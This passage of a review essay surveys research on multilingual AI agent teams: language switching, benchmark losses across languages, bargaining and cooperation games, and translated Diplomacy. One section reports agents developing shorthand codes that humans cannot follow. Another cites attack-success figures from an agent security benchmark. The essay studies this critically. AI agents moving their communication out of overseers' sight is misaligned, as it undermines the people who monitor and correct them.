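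When the user switched from English to another language, all five models usually switched too. They differed greatly when the user switched to English: GPT-5 nearly always answered in English, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ nearly always continued in the language of the earlier conversation. Kim and colleagues call the first behaviour query-following and the second context-anchoring. They suspect that the difference depends on whether a developer trained the model more for consistency or for responding to the user's latest wish.

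Context-anchoring only partly describes Claude Opus 4.5. After an English conversation, it readily switched to the language of the question, but how often it switched between two non-English languages depended on the pair. After a Spanish conversation, it answered an Arabic question in Arabic 81.3% of the time, but after an Arabic conversation, it answered a Spanish question in Spanish only 19.2% of the time. GPT-5 answered in the question's language more than 96% of the time for every pair.

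Models in the middle of the range returned to English less often in longer conversations. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 82.4% of conversations with three to five turns, but in only 60.9% of those with eleven or more. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 55.1% to 42.9%. Agents often work for far more than eleven turns, so if the trend continues, they might be even more likely to keep using the earlier language.

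The researchers also tried instructing the models to "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message". This changed how often GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ returned to English by at most about one percentage point. This was only one wording, and these models are now about a year old or older, so a current model might well follow the instruction. Still, designers can't assume that one line of instructions will determine which language an agent uses.

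Accuracy held fairly steady. Claude Opus 4.5 was right about as often when it answered an English question in Spanish or German as when the whole conversation had been in that language. So it had apparently understood the English question but defaulted to the conversation's earlier language. Only GPT-5's result fits less well, with accuracy falling from 58.7% to 52.5% after a switch back to English. That drop is borderline statistically significant, since the four language versions reuse the same 182 conversations. Kim and colleagues consider accuracy generally stable, which seems reasonable, but a model that does switch could still lose a little accuracy.

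### Why copies of one model may settle in different languages

Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that copies of one model on a team can settle into different languages merely because they have different histories. This is an inference, because the researchers did not test teams.

If one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 had been conversing in English and another in Spanish, they would usually reply to the same English message in different languages. The first would reply in English, as the model did in every all-English conversation. The second would reply in English only 6.0% of the time, the model's rate after Spanish conversations, so the two replies would be in different languages in about 94% of cases. With two copies of GPT-5, this would happen in only 5% or 6% of cases. If the message were in Spanish instead, the two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 would reply in different languages in only about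 3% of cases, because the one with the English history nearly always switches to Spanish. A split is therefore most likely when the shared message is in English, which is presumably the usual language for messages within a team.

The two kinds of model would also react differently to a slip into another language, and neither behaviour is clearly safer. Copies that stick to their own earlier language would ignore a stray message, but once split they could stay split indefinitely, with each reading the other's messages and answering in its own language. Copies that follow the latest message would soon return to a shared language after a split, but a single stray message in Spanish might switch the whole team to Spanish.

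This inference calls for caution because the foreign-language history in the test included the model's own earlier answers as well as the user's questions. A researcher agent that has read Spanish papers but written all its notes in English has a different kind of history and may well stay in English. The researchers also prepared the histories in advance and looked at only one reply after each switch, so the test cannot show what happens over a longer exchange. All four languages were also high-resource.

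Even if such splits occur, they may not harm a team much. The models' steady accuracy suggests that they can read a message in one major language and work on it in another. The harm is probably greater when a copy has settled into a language that the others read badly, so a split between English and isiZulu would likely do more damage than one between English and Spanish.

A simple, direct test would be to give the members of a live team documents in different languages, without telling them which language to use, and record the language of every message. The same record from deployed systems would be more valuable. None of the figures above comes from a team working for real users, so they cannot show how often such a team mixes languages by accident or how often that leads to a failure.

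### Shorthand that agents develop together

Groups of agents can also drift away from plain English without taking up another human language. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform for studying this. In its main scenario, an alien called a Veyru falls ill. One agent is with the patient and can describe its symptoms, but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. The other is a doctor who has to give instructions from a distance. The patient gets worse while they talk, so the agents have a reason to be brief.

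Over repeated rounds, agents on the platform developed codes that people could not understand. In one example, reported by the news site ummid.com in *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), an instruction that began as a full English sentence had shrunk to "@D8fB" some rounds later, and the other agent still acted on it. Agents also combined meaningful parts of these codes into longer messages and formed new expressions from existing parts.

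Agents invented new codes only when they were under pressure to be efficient, ran on a strong model, and had a pause between rounds to discuss what had gone wrong and agree on conventions. Learning an existing code was much easier. Newcomers picked one up just from seeing it in use, and even weaker models that could not have invented a code could learn one.

*AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes Emergence World 2, an experiment in which the company Emergence watched eight simulated worlds of ten agents each for 16 days. In seven of the worlds, all the agents ran on the same model, and the eighth had a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools and access to real news. Within days, the researchers could no longer understand a large part of the messages in some worlds. The unintelligible share approached 55% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 50%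 with GPT-5.5, and passed 40% with Claude Opus 4.8. It reached 20% with DeepSeek v4 Pro and stayed below 5% almost throughout with Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Medium 3.5. The Grok 4.3 world collapsed on the fourth day.

Most of the expressions the researchers could decipher were English words with new meanings. In the GPT world, "clean null" meant that someone had checked for a signal and found none, and the agents used it 863 times. In the mixed world, a "cold read" was an independent check to settle a dispute. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. One agent introduced a phrase, others adopted it, and soon they used it without explanation, as people do in an office.

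Neither experiment shows that the agents wanted to exclude people, although the title of Fernández de Lis's article suggests it. The GlossoGen researchers found codes even where the agents had no need to hide anything, and brevity is enough to explain them. It is also unclear how well the agents in Emergence World understood each other. The high figures there show only that people could not follow them, and some of the phrases, such as "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted", may have had no settled meaning for anyone. In GlossoGen, by contrast, an agent has to act on a message, so a code that means nothing to its reader fails.

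Such shorthand is a separate problem from the Tower of Babel, because the agents develop it together and it leaves out the people who supervise them. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) is about whether people can still monitor the agents and step in for one of them when needed. Neither GlossoGen nor Emergence World is evidence that teams of agents drift into using different human languages.

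Shorthand could still cause a similar loss if two groups with different shorthands had to work together. A "cold read" might mean nothing, or something else, to agents from another world. But the agents should learn each other's shorthand fairly quickly, given how easily newcomers learned the codes in GlossoGen. A model that reads Quechua badly has much more to learn, because a language has far more words and grammar than a code for one task.

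## Tests of single agents: the cost of working in another language

Some of a mixed-language team's loss would occur even if its members never communicated. In a simple majority vote, an average loss of 4 to 7.5 points per member would be enough to produce the whole drop in the May experiment. Researchers have measured these individual losses by giving one agent the same tasks in several languages. The losses range from almost nothing to about 30 points, depending on the task, the language and, more than one might expect, the quality of the translation.

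### Why the type of task matters

In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated 805 tasks from four English benchmarks into eleven other languages, including German, Arabic, Korean and Hindi. GAIA contains everyday research questions that take several steps to answer, SWE-bench covers bugs in real software, and MATH contains difficult school mathematics problems. ASB, the Agent Security Benchmark, measures how often an attacker can get an agent to misuse its tools, so a higher score is worse. The researchers translated only the tasks and left the documents, code and tools in English, because people who work in other languages often have to use English-based systems.

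Hofman and colleagues first tested each benchmark with its own specialised agent and model. On GAIA, accuracy fell from 47% in English to 31% in Arabic. On ASB, they report that successful attacks rose by up to 27 points, although their results by language show a largest rise of 26, from 32.7% in English to 58.7% in Chinese. They then ran all four agents on the same model, GPT-5 mini, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

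| Benchmark | English | Average of the other languages | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (correct answers) | 55.3% | 46.2% | 43.0% to 50.9% |
| SWE-bench (solved tasks) | 32% | 31.7% | 29% to 35% |
| MATH (correct answers) | 82% | 81.1% | 77% to 84% |
| ASB (successful attacks) | 32.7% | 47.3% | 39.2% to 58.7% |

The researchers attribute the pattern to how much of each task is ordinary prose. A bug report is largely code, and a formula looks the same in every language, whereas a GAIA question is almost all prose. Four benchmarks that differ in many other ways are too few to establish this. But the researchers also gave the GAIA agent the MATH problems, and it lost only about one point on average, compared with 12 on GAIA, so the agent itself was not the reason for the difference.

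Even on MATH, losses in some languages were larger than the average. GPT-4, the model in the original MATH test, lost 7 to 10 points in Hindi, Japanese and Korean, while GPT-5 mini lost only 1 to 5.

The exam questions in the May experiment were mostly prose, so they resemble GAIA more than MATH in that way. A mixed-language team that mainly exchanges code would probably lose less performance. The ASB results also suggest that an attacker could target whichever team member works in the language where the model is easiest to fool. That language varies by model. Qwen 2, for example, resisted attacks slightly better in Chinese than in English.

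### How much of the loss comes from the translation

A translated benchmark can make an agent look worse than it is. For *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) had linguists review the GAIA tasks from MAPS in five languages, and the linguists changed at least 81% of the tasks in each. The correct answer to one question was CUB, the three-letter country code for Cuba, but the Arabic answer key contained the word for a lion cub, so an agent that answered correctly would have got no credit.

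On the repaired tasks, three models from 2026 scored between 10.9 and 32.7 points higher. The average gap to English across models and languages shrank from about 34 points to 13. The remaining gaps ranged from 3.1 points for GPT-5.4 in German to 30.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 in Arabic. The linguists had also moved some tasks to local settings, for example by replacing American highways with Korean roads, which may have changed the difficulty. Still, most of the apparent loss seems to have come from flaws in the original tasks.

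The 16-point drop in MAPS is therefore probably an overestimate. Native speakers judged 94% of a large sample of its translations to be answerable, but they compared the translations with the English text, so they could have missed clear questions with wrong answer keys.

Hofman and colleagues also tried translating the GAIA tasks back into English before the agent saw them. This raised average accuracy from 35.8% to 42%, still short of the 47.4% the agent achieved on the original English tasks. Faulty answer keys and errors from the repeated translation seem the more likely causes of the remaining gap. Hofman and colleagues attribute it to deeper limits in how agents reason across languages, which is hard to accept because an agent with an English prompt no longer has to reason about a foreign-language one.

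In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these errors directly. They had agents work on a simulated phone and used a model to translate its emails, calendar and contacts into ten languages. Each of seven agents got three attempts at every task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. All seven did better in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points.

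For Claude Opus 4.7, the researchers traced 55% of the gap to the agent's own mistakes, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to faulty grading. The gap was 14.0 points on single attempts, so the agent's mistakes accounted for roughly 8 points. The gap fell to 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, which means the agent could often still solve a task in another language, but less reliably. That matters in a team, where the next agent usually receives the result of a single attempt.

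Larger models did not close the gap with English. Among four sizes of Qwen 3.5, the gap was 8.1 points for the smallest model and 12.7 for the largest. But the largest model also scored much higher in English, so it lost about the same or a slightly smaller share of its English score (roughly 40%, compared with 45% for the smallest).

One of the translation faults could also occur when one agent hands a request to another. A user with two American contacts asks the agent to "delete my contact from the US". In English, the singular "contact" shows that the user means only one, so the agent asks which to delete. The Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian versions did not make this clear, and the agent deleted both. An agent that passed on the request in Mandarin could leave out the same information, even if it and the agent reading it were both fluent.

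### Reading evidence in another language

In *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) changed the language of the evidence instead of the task. Their benchmark, Cross-Lingual BrowseComp-Plus, has 830 difficult questions in English, which an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. In the main test, all the documents that support a question's answer are in the same language, one of twelve that include Chinese, Japanese, Yoruba and isiZulu. The evidence stays in English for about one question in twelve.

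The best agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, saw its score fall from 64.7% to 42.3%. Much of the drop came from searching, since the share of the supporting documents it found also fell, from 72.8% to 53.8%. To remove the effect of searching, Lu and colleagues ran an "oracle" test on three other agents, giving each all the supporting documents at the start. For two of them, they also ran a version in which the instructions and the question were in the same language as the evidence.

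| Instructions and question | Evidence | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 90.36% | 94.70% |
| English | Other language | 77.59% | 85.28% |
| Other language | Other language | 71.67% | 79.90% |

When the evidence was in another language, the smaller model lost 12.77 points, the larger one lost 9.42, and a third model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, lost 4.70. This test is the closest of these to a handoff, because the agent receives the information it needs in a language that differs from its instructions.

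Mixing languages does not seem to have caused the loss. If switching between English and, for example, Korean had confused the models, they should have done better with everything in Korean, but they did worse by another 5.92 and 5.38 points (last row of the table). Lu and colleagues ran each version only once, but with 830 questions, differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. The models apparently follow instructions better in English, whatever language the documents are in.

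This complicates the comparison between mixed-language and single-language teams. If an agent writing in isiZulu does better when some of the text around it is in English, its individual work would be better in a mixed team than in an all-isiZulu one. That improvement could offset points lost to poor coordination, so a mixed team could match the average of the single-language teams even if it coordinated worse.

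The results for each language are less precise because they come from only about 70 questions per language. With isiZulu evidence, the three models got between 67% and 78% right in the oracle test, compared with 91% to 93% on the questions that kept their English evidence. Japanese was at least as hard as isiZulu, although it has far more digital text. Yet Qwen got 94% right with evidence in Yoruba, a low-resource language. So the amount of text available in a language only roughly predicts how well an agent will read it.

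### Wrong answers instead of refusals

The agent benchmarks cover at most a dozen languages each. Mukherjee and colleagues tested five frontier models in 203 languages, but with shorter tasks and without tools. They sorted the 141 languages in their long-form writing test into six classes by how much digital text and other language data exists, from class 0 (the least) to class 5 (the most).

| Model | Translation into English | Translation from English | Working code | Right language, class 0 | Right language, class 1 |
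|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 35.4 | 76.0% | 73.9% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.1 | 30.0 | 85.5% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29.3 | 31.0 | 64.5% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.3 | 27.6 | 65.1% | 69.6% | 86.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 31.1 | 25.0 | 59.4% | 76.5% | 71.3% |

The translation scores measure how closely a translation matches a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns show how often the models wrote long texts in the language the prompt asked for. No model was best at everything, so a team's designer would have to consider both the agents' tasks and their languages when choosing a model.

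The models rarely refuse a task, so their weaknesses appear as errors, which can be hard to notice. In the code tests, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote valid Python for 99.5% of the tasks, but only 85.5% of its programs did what the task required. A colleague that only checked whether the code was valid would pass on most of the faulty programs. Not all of these failures are due to language, since models also make programming mistakes in English.

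The figures for the smallest languages are uncertain too, because the researchers' language identifier recognised only 90.0% of known samples from class 0. Gemini's 89.3% may therefore be close to perfect. The measure also would not detect bad text in the right language.

### Why models are weaker in some languages

The obvious cause is the uneven training data that produces incidental multilingualism. This would matter less if everything a model learned in English carried over to other languages, but experiments suggest that only some of it does.

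Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, used artificial languages to test whether models transfer what they learn from one language to another. They presented English text in up to eight versions that were identical except that each used its own set of tokens. A small model trained on eight versions needed about five times as many training steps as one trained on a single version to predict text equally accurately. It needed no extra steps when corresponding tokens in all the versions started with the same internal values. The model could therefore share what it learned across versions, but ordinary training did not lead it to do so.

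In the worst case, where nothing learned in one language carries over to another, a language with 1% of the training data would need a hundred times as much data overall to be learned as well as it would be alone. Howe and Wingate trained small models on English and Chinese Wikipedia and found that a shared vocabulary worked only slightly better than two separate ones, although the names, numbers and words that real languages share should help. They don't claim that this holds for large models, but they cite a 2025 study by Goldman and colleagues in which frontier models answering without extended reasoning often failed to recall a fact in one language if Wikipedia had it only in another.

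Another possible cause is that models process other languages through English-like internal states. On this view, a model converts a Turkish question into something close to its English equivalent, works on that, and converts the result back into Turkish. Meaning could be lost in both conversions, especially in languages the model handles poorly. Lu and colleagues got better results with English instructions, which fits this idea, but the same results would also fit a model trained to follow instructions mostly in English.

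Evidence from inside the models suggests that they do not convert everything fully into English. Mukherjee and colleagues cite earlier work that found some components that function alike across languages and others that are specific to one. Park and colleagues found that internal states leaned towards whichever language supplied the grammar. How much of an agent's loss in performance comes from conversion into English is unknown.

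### What tests of single agents leave out

The individual losses in these tests are often large enough to account for the whole drop in the May experiment, but the tests were run under different conditions. The agent benchmarks include only three of the experiment's eight non-English languages (Mandarin, Turkish and isiZulu), and none includes Quechua. Most of the benchmark tasks also take many steps, so an agent has more chances to go wrong than on a multiple-choice question.

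In these tests, no agent depends on a message from another. The foreign-language documents in Lu and colleagues' test were careful translations by GPT-5.4, and bilingual experts rated samples in every language above 4 out of 5 on average. In a team, an isiZulu message comes from a model that may write isiZulu badly, and the model reading it may also be weak in the language. These weaknesses could add up, or a copy of the same model might understand the odd phrasing better than a native speaker would, because it would have written the message in much the same way. Tests of single agents can't show which of these happens, and they also leave out the signs a team uses to decide whose answer counts.

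The English benchmark that Caciolai and colleagues translated has a part called Agent2Agent, for agents that work with other agents. They left it out of the translation because their methods for translating and grading tasks did not yet cover it. A translated version could show whether an agent that handles a language well by itself also does so when another agent writes to it in that language.

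## Games in one language at a time: whether the same model behaves alike

Games are better than tests with an answer key at revealing shifted behaviour, a change in how an agent acts when its working language changes. Such tests rarely reveal it because they record only whether an answer was right. In a game, a player often has several reasonable choices, such as trusting or not trusting the other player. Researchers can keep the rules, payoffs and model fixed, change the language both players use, and see whether their choices change.

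Different results do not always mean different conduct, though. An agent that makes an illegal move or misses a winning one is playing worse, which is another case of weaker individual work. Conduct differs when an agent understands the rules but offers the other player 38 units instead of 43. Many game scores reflect both skill and conduct.

### Cooperation in English, Arabic and Vietnamese

FAIRGAME is a software framework for running games between language-model agents. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) used FAIRGAME to run more than 5,700 games in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. Both players in a game used the same language and the same model, either GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick.

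Most of the games were versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player picks A or B without knowing the other's choice and then receives a penalty. In the standard version, the penalty is 2 each if both pick B and 6 each if both pick A. If only one picks A, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10. Picking A is better for a player whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both pick A than if they both pick B. Picking B is therefore called cooperating, and picking A is called defecting.

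The researchers also tried two other sets of penalties. Some games had one round and others had ten. The instructions described each agent as either cooperative or selfish, and in half of the games the agents sent each other a message before every choice.

The messages lowered Llama 4 Maverick's penalties in Arabic and, by more, in most of the English games, but raised them in Vietnamese. Its average penalties were still lowest in Vietnamese, which means it cooperated most in that language. With GPT-4o, messages slightly raised the penalties in all three languages. Buscemi and colleagues show the sizes of these effects only in charts.

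The other game was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. If both pick A, the first player gets a reward of 10 and the second gets 7. If both pick B, the rewards are swapped, and if they pick differently, neither gets anything. In this game, messages tended to help Llama 4 Maverick in Vietnamese and often hurt it slightly in English and Arabic, the reverse of the pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers ran each set-up only ten times and the margins of error were wide, so this reversal may not be real.

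The Prisoner's Dilemma results probably reflect conduct more than skill, because the rules are short and both choices are legal. But the agents' personality descriptions also changed with the language. Native speakers adapted the words for "cooperative" and "selfish", and if the Vietnamese word for "selfish" sounds milder than the English one, the agents may have been responding to that word rather than to Vietnamese in general. Games without personality descriptions would help rule this out.

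### Bargaining in English and three Indian languages

Bargaining lets agents differ more, because they choose amounts as well as whether to accept. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games in English, Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a pool of 100 units, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In Buy-Sell, a seller and a buyer haggle over a price. In Resource Exchange, each player starts with a stock of two kinds of items and can trade with the other.

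| Result | English | Gujarati | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum: proposals accepted | 93.1% | 84.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Ultimatum: average first offer | 43.3 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 38.0 |
| Buy-Sell: agreements | 97.1% | 98.8% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Resource Exchange: agreements | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Resource Exchange: items traded | 16.1 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 |

The clearest change in behavior is the low first offer in Punjabi. An offer of 38 is as legal and as easy to write as one of 43, so it does not look like a mistake. The low offer also appeared when the researchers reworded the instructions. In Gujarati, the average offer was the same as in English, but responders accepted less often. They may have been stricter, or they may have received more very low offers, since offers in Gujarati varied more.

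The results only partly support Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that the Indian languages make agreement less stable in games where players compete over a fixed amount, but encourage exploration in games where both can gain. Buy-Sell is also a contest over a fixed amount, and agreement there was, if anything, more common in the Indian languages. In Resource Exchange, the agents did trade about 16% more items in the Indian languages than in English. But the two players' average payoffs add up to 60 in every language, so the extra trades did not make the pair any better off, at least as the researchers scored the game.

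In an earlier version of the paper, playing Buy-Sell in Marwadi, a language of Rajasthan, appeared to shift the advantage from the buyer, who usually had it, to the seller. The revised version leaves out Marwadi and finds no significant difference between the remaining languages in how buyers and sellers divided the gains.

The set-up makes it hard to attribute even the remaining differences to language alone. The instructions were in English, but only the games in the other three languages included the lines "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly." In the Punjabi games, a model might take these lines as a request to play a stereotypical Punjabi trader. The researchers tested other wordings, including one in the target language, but each still assigned the agent a language. A fairer comparison would also tell the English agents to bargain only in English.

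Each game also paired two different models out of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all now old. Some of the averages may reflect one weak player. In the earlier version's Ultimatum games against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo earned an average of 44 units as the proposer in English but only 26 in Gujarati, where the Claude models still earned between 42 and 56. That looks more like weaker skill than a different bargaining style.

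### Whether debaters repeat themselves

Language might also affect how agents argue. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, Lai (2026) had four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, debate 71 motions in each of six languages. Each debate had eight turns, and each model kept the same role on a given motion in all six languages.

Lai used another model to split each turn into separate claims, then measured how similar in meaning each claim was to the closest earlier claim in the same debate. Only the Chinese debates repeated earlier arguments more than the English ones by all three measures of similarity. The gap was about 0.05 on a scale where 1 means identical. By one measure, 28.8% of the Chinese claims and 11.2% of the English ones were among the fifth of claims most similar to something already said. All four models showed the gap. Asking them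 for new arguments reduced repetition in both languages but did not clearly narrow the gap.

However, most of the gap seems to come from how the methods handle Chinese text. When Lai translated a sample of the Chinese debates into English and measured them again, the gap shrank from 0.047 to 0.009, or 0.014 after adjusting for the effects of translation. The small gap that remains may reflect a real difference in behavior. A high score also does not always mean pointless repetition, since a speaker has to return to a claim to rebut it.

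Such a difference could help or hurt a team that discusses its answers. Agents that return to old arguments may check them more thoroughly, or they may run out of rounds before anyone raises a new objection.

### Negotiation and dialogue games as tests of skill

Other studies score how well two copies of a model play a game together. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) uses three such games in English, German and Italian. In Deal or No Deal, the players divide items that each values differently. They talk, then submit secret proposals, and both get zero if the proposals conflict. In Clean Up, the players have to make their two grids of objects match, but neither can see the other's grid. In Air Balloon Survival, they have to agree on what to keep in a sinking balloon.

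The researchers ran several of the models both with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before replying). The scores below combine how often the players finished a game properly with how well they did, and the maximum is 100.

| Model | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 95.2 | 94.1 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 62.5 | 57.1 | 63.5 |
| Claude 4 with reasoning | 87.9 | 86.7 | 85.1 |
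| Claude 4 without reasoning | 66.1 | 62.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen-3 with reasoning | 78.2 | 74.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen-3 without reasoning | 19.4 | 16.4 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning | 72.4 | 57.1 | 57.6 |

In this table, reasoning made far more difference than language for the three models tested both with and without it. GPT-5 gained 25 to 37 points from reasoning, while its scores with reasoning differed by only 7 points between languages. DeepSeek-V3.1, which the researchers ran only without reasoning, lost about 15 points outside English. Each score comes from about a hundred games, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

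An agent may reason in one language and write in another. Claude 4 reasoned in German or Italian about 84% of the time when the game was in that language. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so only 6% of the time in German and 3% in Italian, and otherwise mostly used English. Two Qwen agents negotiating in German may therefore both plan mostly in English, which could make their behavior vary less across languages than their messages suggest.

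In a larger study, *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 91.8 in English and 92.0 in Maltese, although there is very little Maltese text on the web. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model, fell from 65.6 in English to 40.5 in Irish.

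The researchers report separately how many games a model finished and how well it played them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.4 in English and 69.1 in Arabic. It finished 94.1% of its English games and 83.5% of its Arabic ones, and the quality of its finished games fell from 89.6 to 82.8. More than half of the drop in score therefore came from unfinished games, which usually ended because a player failed to follow the formatting instructions, and that is little evidence of how good its strategy was.

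Some of the differences may come from the test setup rather than the models. Both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 did worse in Spanish than in Maltese, which is hard to explain by their command of the two languages. Native speakers had checked the translated game files in only six languages, and Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues attribute a few near-total failures to the software that reads the players' answers. They also ran each language only once.

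Even perfect data of this kind would not show whether a model behaves alike in two languages, because two pairs of agents can earn the same score in Deal or No Deal in different ways. One pair might always let the first speaker choose, while the other trades offers until both agents are satisfied. This difference is harmless as long as all the agents on a team share a language, but it might cause problems if an agent with one habit had to negotiate with an agent that had the other.

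### Two languages in the same game

*Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating skill from strategy. Two copies of a model play against each other, and each copy gets the rules and game state in its own language. The researchers ran 518,400 matches across eight languages, six games and three small models (Gemma 4, Qwen 3 and Ministral 3). English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was among the weakest.

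In Nim, the difference is clearly one of skill. Players take turns removing objects from piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. A known formula gives the best move. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the first player can force a win by taking two objects from the pile of three. In Arabic and Hebrew, Qwen and Ministral mentioned this strategy less often, made the right first move less often and won less. When they did mention it, they had usually switched to the Latin alphabet while reasoning. The models had learned the strategy but often failed to use it in those languages.

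In Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards, the difference looks more like one of style. Qwen bluffed with the worst card more than twice as often in some languages as in others, but this hardly affected how often it won. That is plausible, because two copies can bluff at different rates and still play equally well. In the standard one-round game, the first player can bluff with the worst card up to a third of the time without giving the opponent an advantage, as long as it bets three times as often with the best card.

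The researchers also had Gemma reason in a language other than the game's. In tic-tac-toe, German was its weakest language, and reasoning in English closed 89% of the gap between German and its best language. In SimpleTak, where players try to connect two sides of a board, it closed 60%. Most of the loss in these two games therefore came from reasoning in German, not from misunderstanding the German instructions. In Kuhn poker, English was not one of the two most helpful languages to reason in, and the gap was small to begin with.

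The six games include a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players exchange messages, each in its own language. Each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets 0. The player with more points at the end wins.

Cheng and colleagues score each language by its wins minus its losses, as a share of all its games, which gives a number from −1 to 1. The gap between the best and worst languages was 0.03 for Qwen, 0.25 for Gemma and 0.74 for Ministral. In a completed game, a player can only fall behind if its opponent defects more often than it does. Ministral's large gap therefore suggests that copies of the model playing in some languages exploited copies playing in others. Invalid answers may also explain some of the gap, because a player that fails to correct one loses immediately.

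The margin does not show how well the two players did together. If both cooperate for nine rounds and one defects in the tenth, they finish with 32 and 27 points, or 59 together. If both defect for nine rounds and only one defects in the tenth, they finish with 14 and 9, or 23 together. Both games have a five-point margin and count as one win and one loss. A team's success depends on the total, which the researchers could calculate from the same games.

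### How two reasonable habits can clash

The Battle of the Sexes shows what a team could lose. Suppose two copies of a model choose without exchanging messages, and both know they are called agent 1 and agent 2. In English, the model habitually settles such conflicts in favour of the agent with the lower number, so it picks A, while in Vietnamese it favours the agent with the higher number and picks B. These habits are invented, but the payoffs come from Buscemi and colleagues.

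| Agent 1 works in | Agent 2 works in | Choices | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | A and A | 10 and 7 |
| Vietnamese | Vietnamese | B and B | 7 and 10 |
| English | Vietnamese | A and B | 0 and 0 |
| Vietnamese | English | B and A | 0 and 0 |

Either habit works well if both agents share it. Each same-language pair earns 17 points, but a mixed pair earns nothing, even though neither agent has misunderstood the rules or played badly by the standards of its own language. Testing each language separately would not reveal this problem, because both languages would get the same total score.

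Real habits are rarely so strict. Let p be the probability that an agent working in English picks A, and q the probability that one working in Vietnamese does. If the agents choose independently, a mixed pair makes the same choice with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The agreement rate for mixed-language pairs is lower than the average for the two same-language pairs by (p − q)². If p is 90% and q is 10%, same-language pairs agree 82% of the time and mixed pairs only 18%, a loss of 64 percentage points. If p is 60% and q is 40%, the loss is only 4 points. In a game like this, coordination therefore suffers seriously only when behaviour differs greatly between languages.

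Mixing languages can also help. Suppose instead that agents insist on their own preferred option in English and give way in Vietnamese. Two English agents then pick A and B, two Vietnamese agents pick B and A, and both pairs get nothing. A mixed pair always agrees, because one agent insists and the other gives way. The result depends on whether the two agents' habits are compatible, and identical habits are not always compatible.

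Agents that play several rounds or talk beforehand might recover from a clash, but not necessarily quickly. In Buscemi and colleagues' ten-round games without messages, GPT-4o pairs that shared a language almost never made the same choice at first and reached only moderate agreement. With messages, they improved less and agreed less often overall.

It is not yet known whether real language habits clash in this way. Buscemi and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues, and both groups led by Hakimov always had the two players use the same language, so they could not test this. Cheng and colleagues did mix languages, but none of their six games rewards players simply for making the same choice. A direct test would have one copy of a model play the Battle of the Sexes in English and another in Vietnamese, then compare their total reward with the average for the two same-language pairs. The test should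 also swap the roles, because a habit that works for agent 1 may fail for agent 2.

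## Games between two language groups joined by a translator

A mixed-language game is evidence about teamwork only if researchers measure how well the players do together. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, June 2026) reports such measurements. Seven copies of one model, split into two language groups, negotiated with each other while a separate translation model translated messages between the groups. The study mainly tested whether better translations lead to better play, but its games also show what can happen when messages are translated between agents that each work in a language they handle well.

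### How Welfare Diplomacy works

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of early 20th-century European powers and fight over supply centres, the map spaces that allow a power to maintain military units. The players negotiate in private, then submit orders that all take effect at once. Nobody can enforce a promise. The first player to hold 18 centres wins, so one player's gain is always a loss for others.

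Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, changed the scoring so that all the players can gain at once. After every winter, each power receives

welfare points = supply centres − military units

The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to score as many points as possible. In one of the 2026 games, Turkey had four centres and three units at the end of 1901. It promised Austria not to build a fourth unit, which was worth one point that winter.

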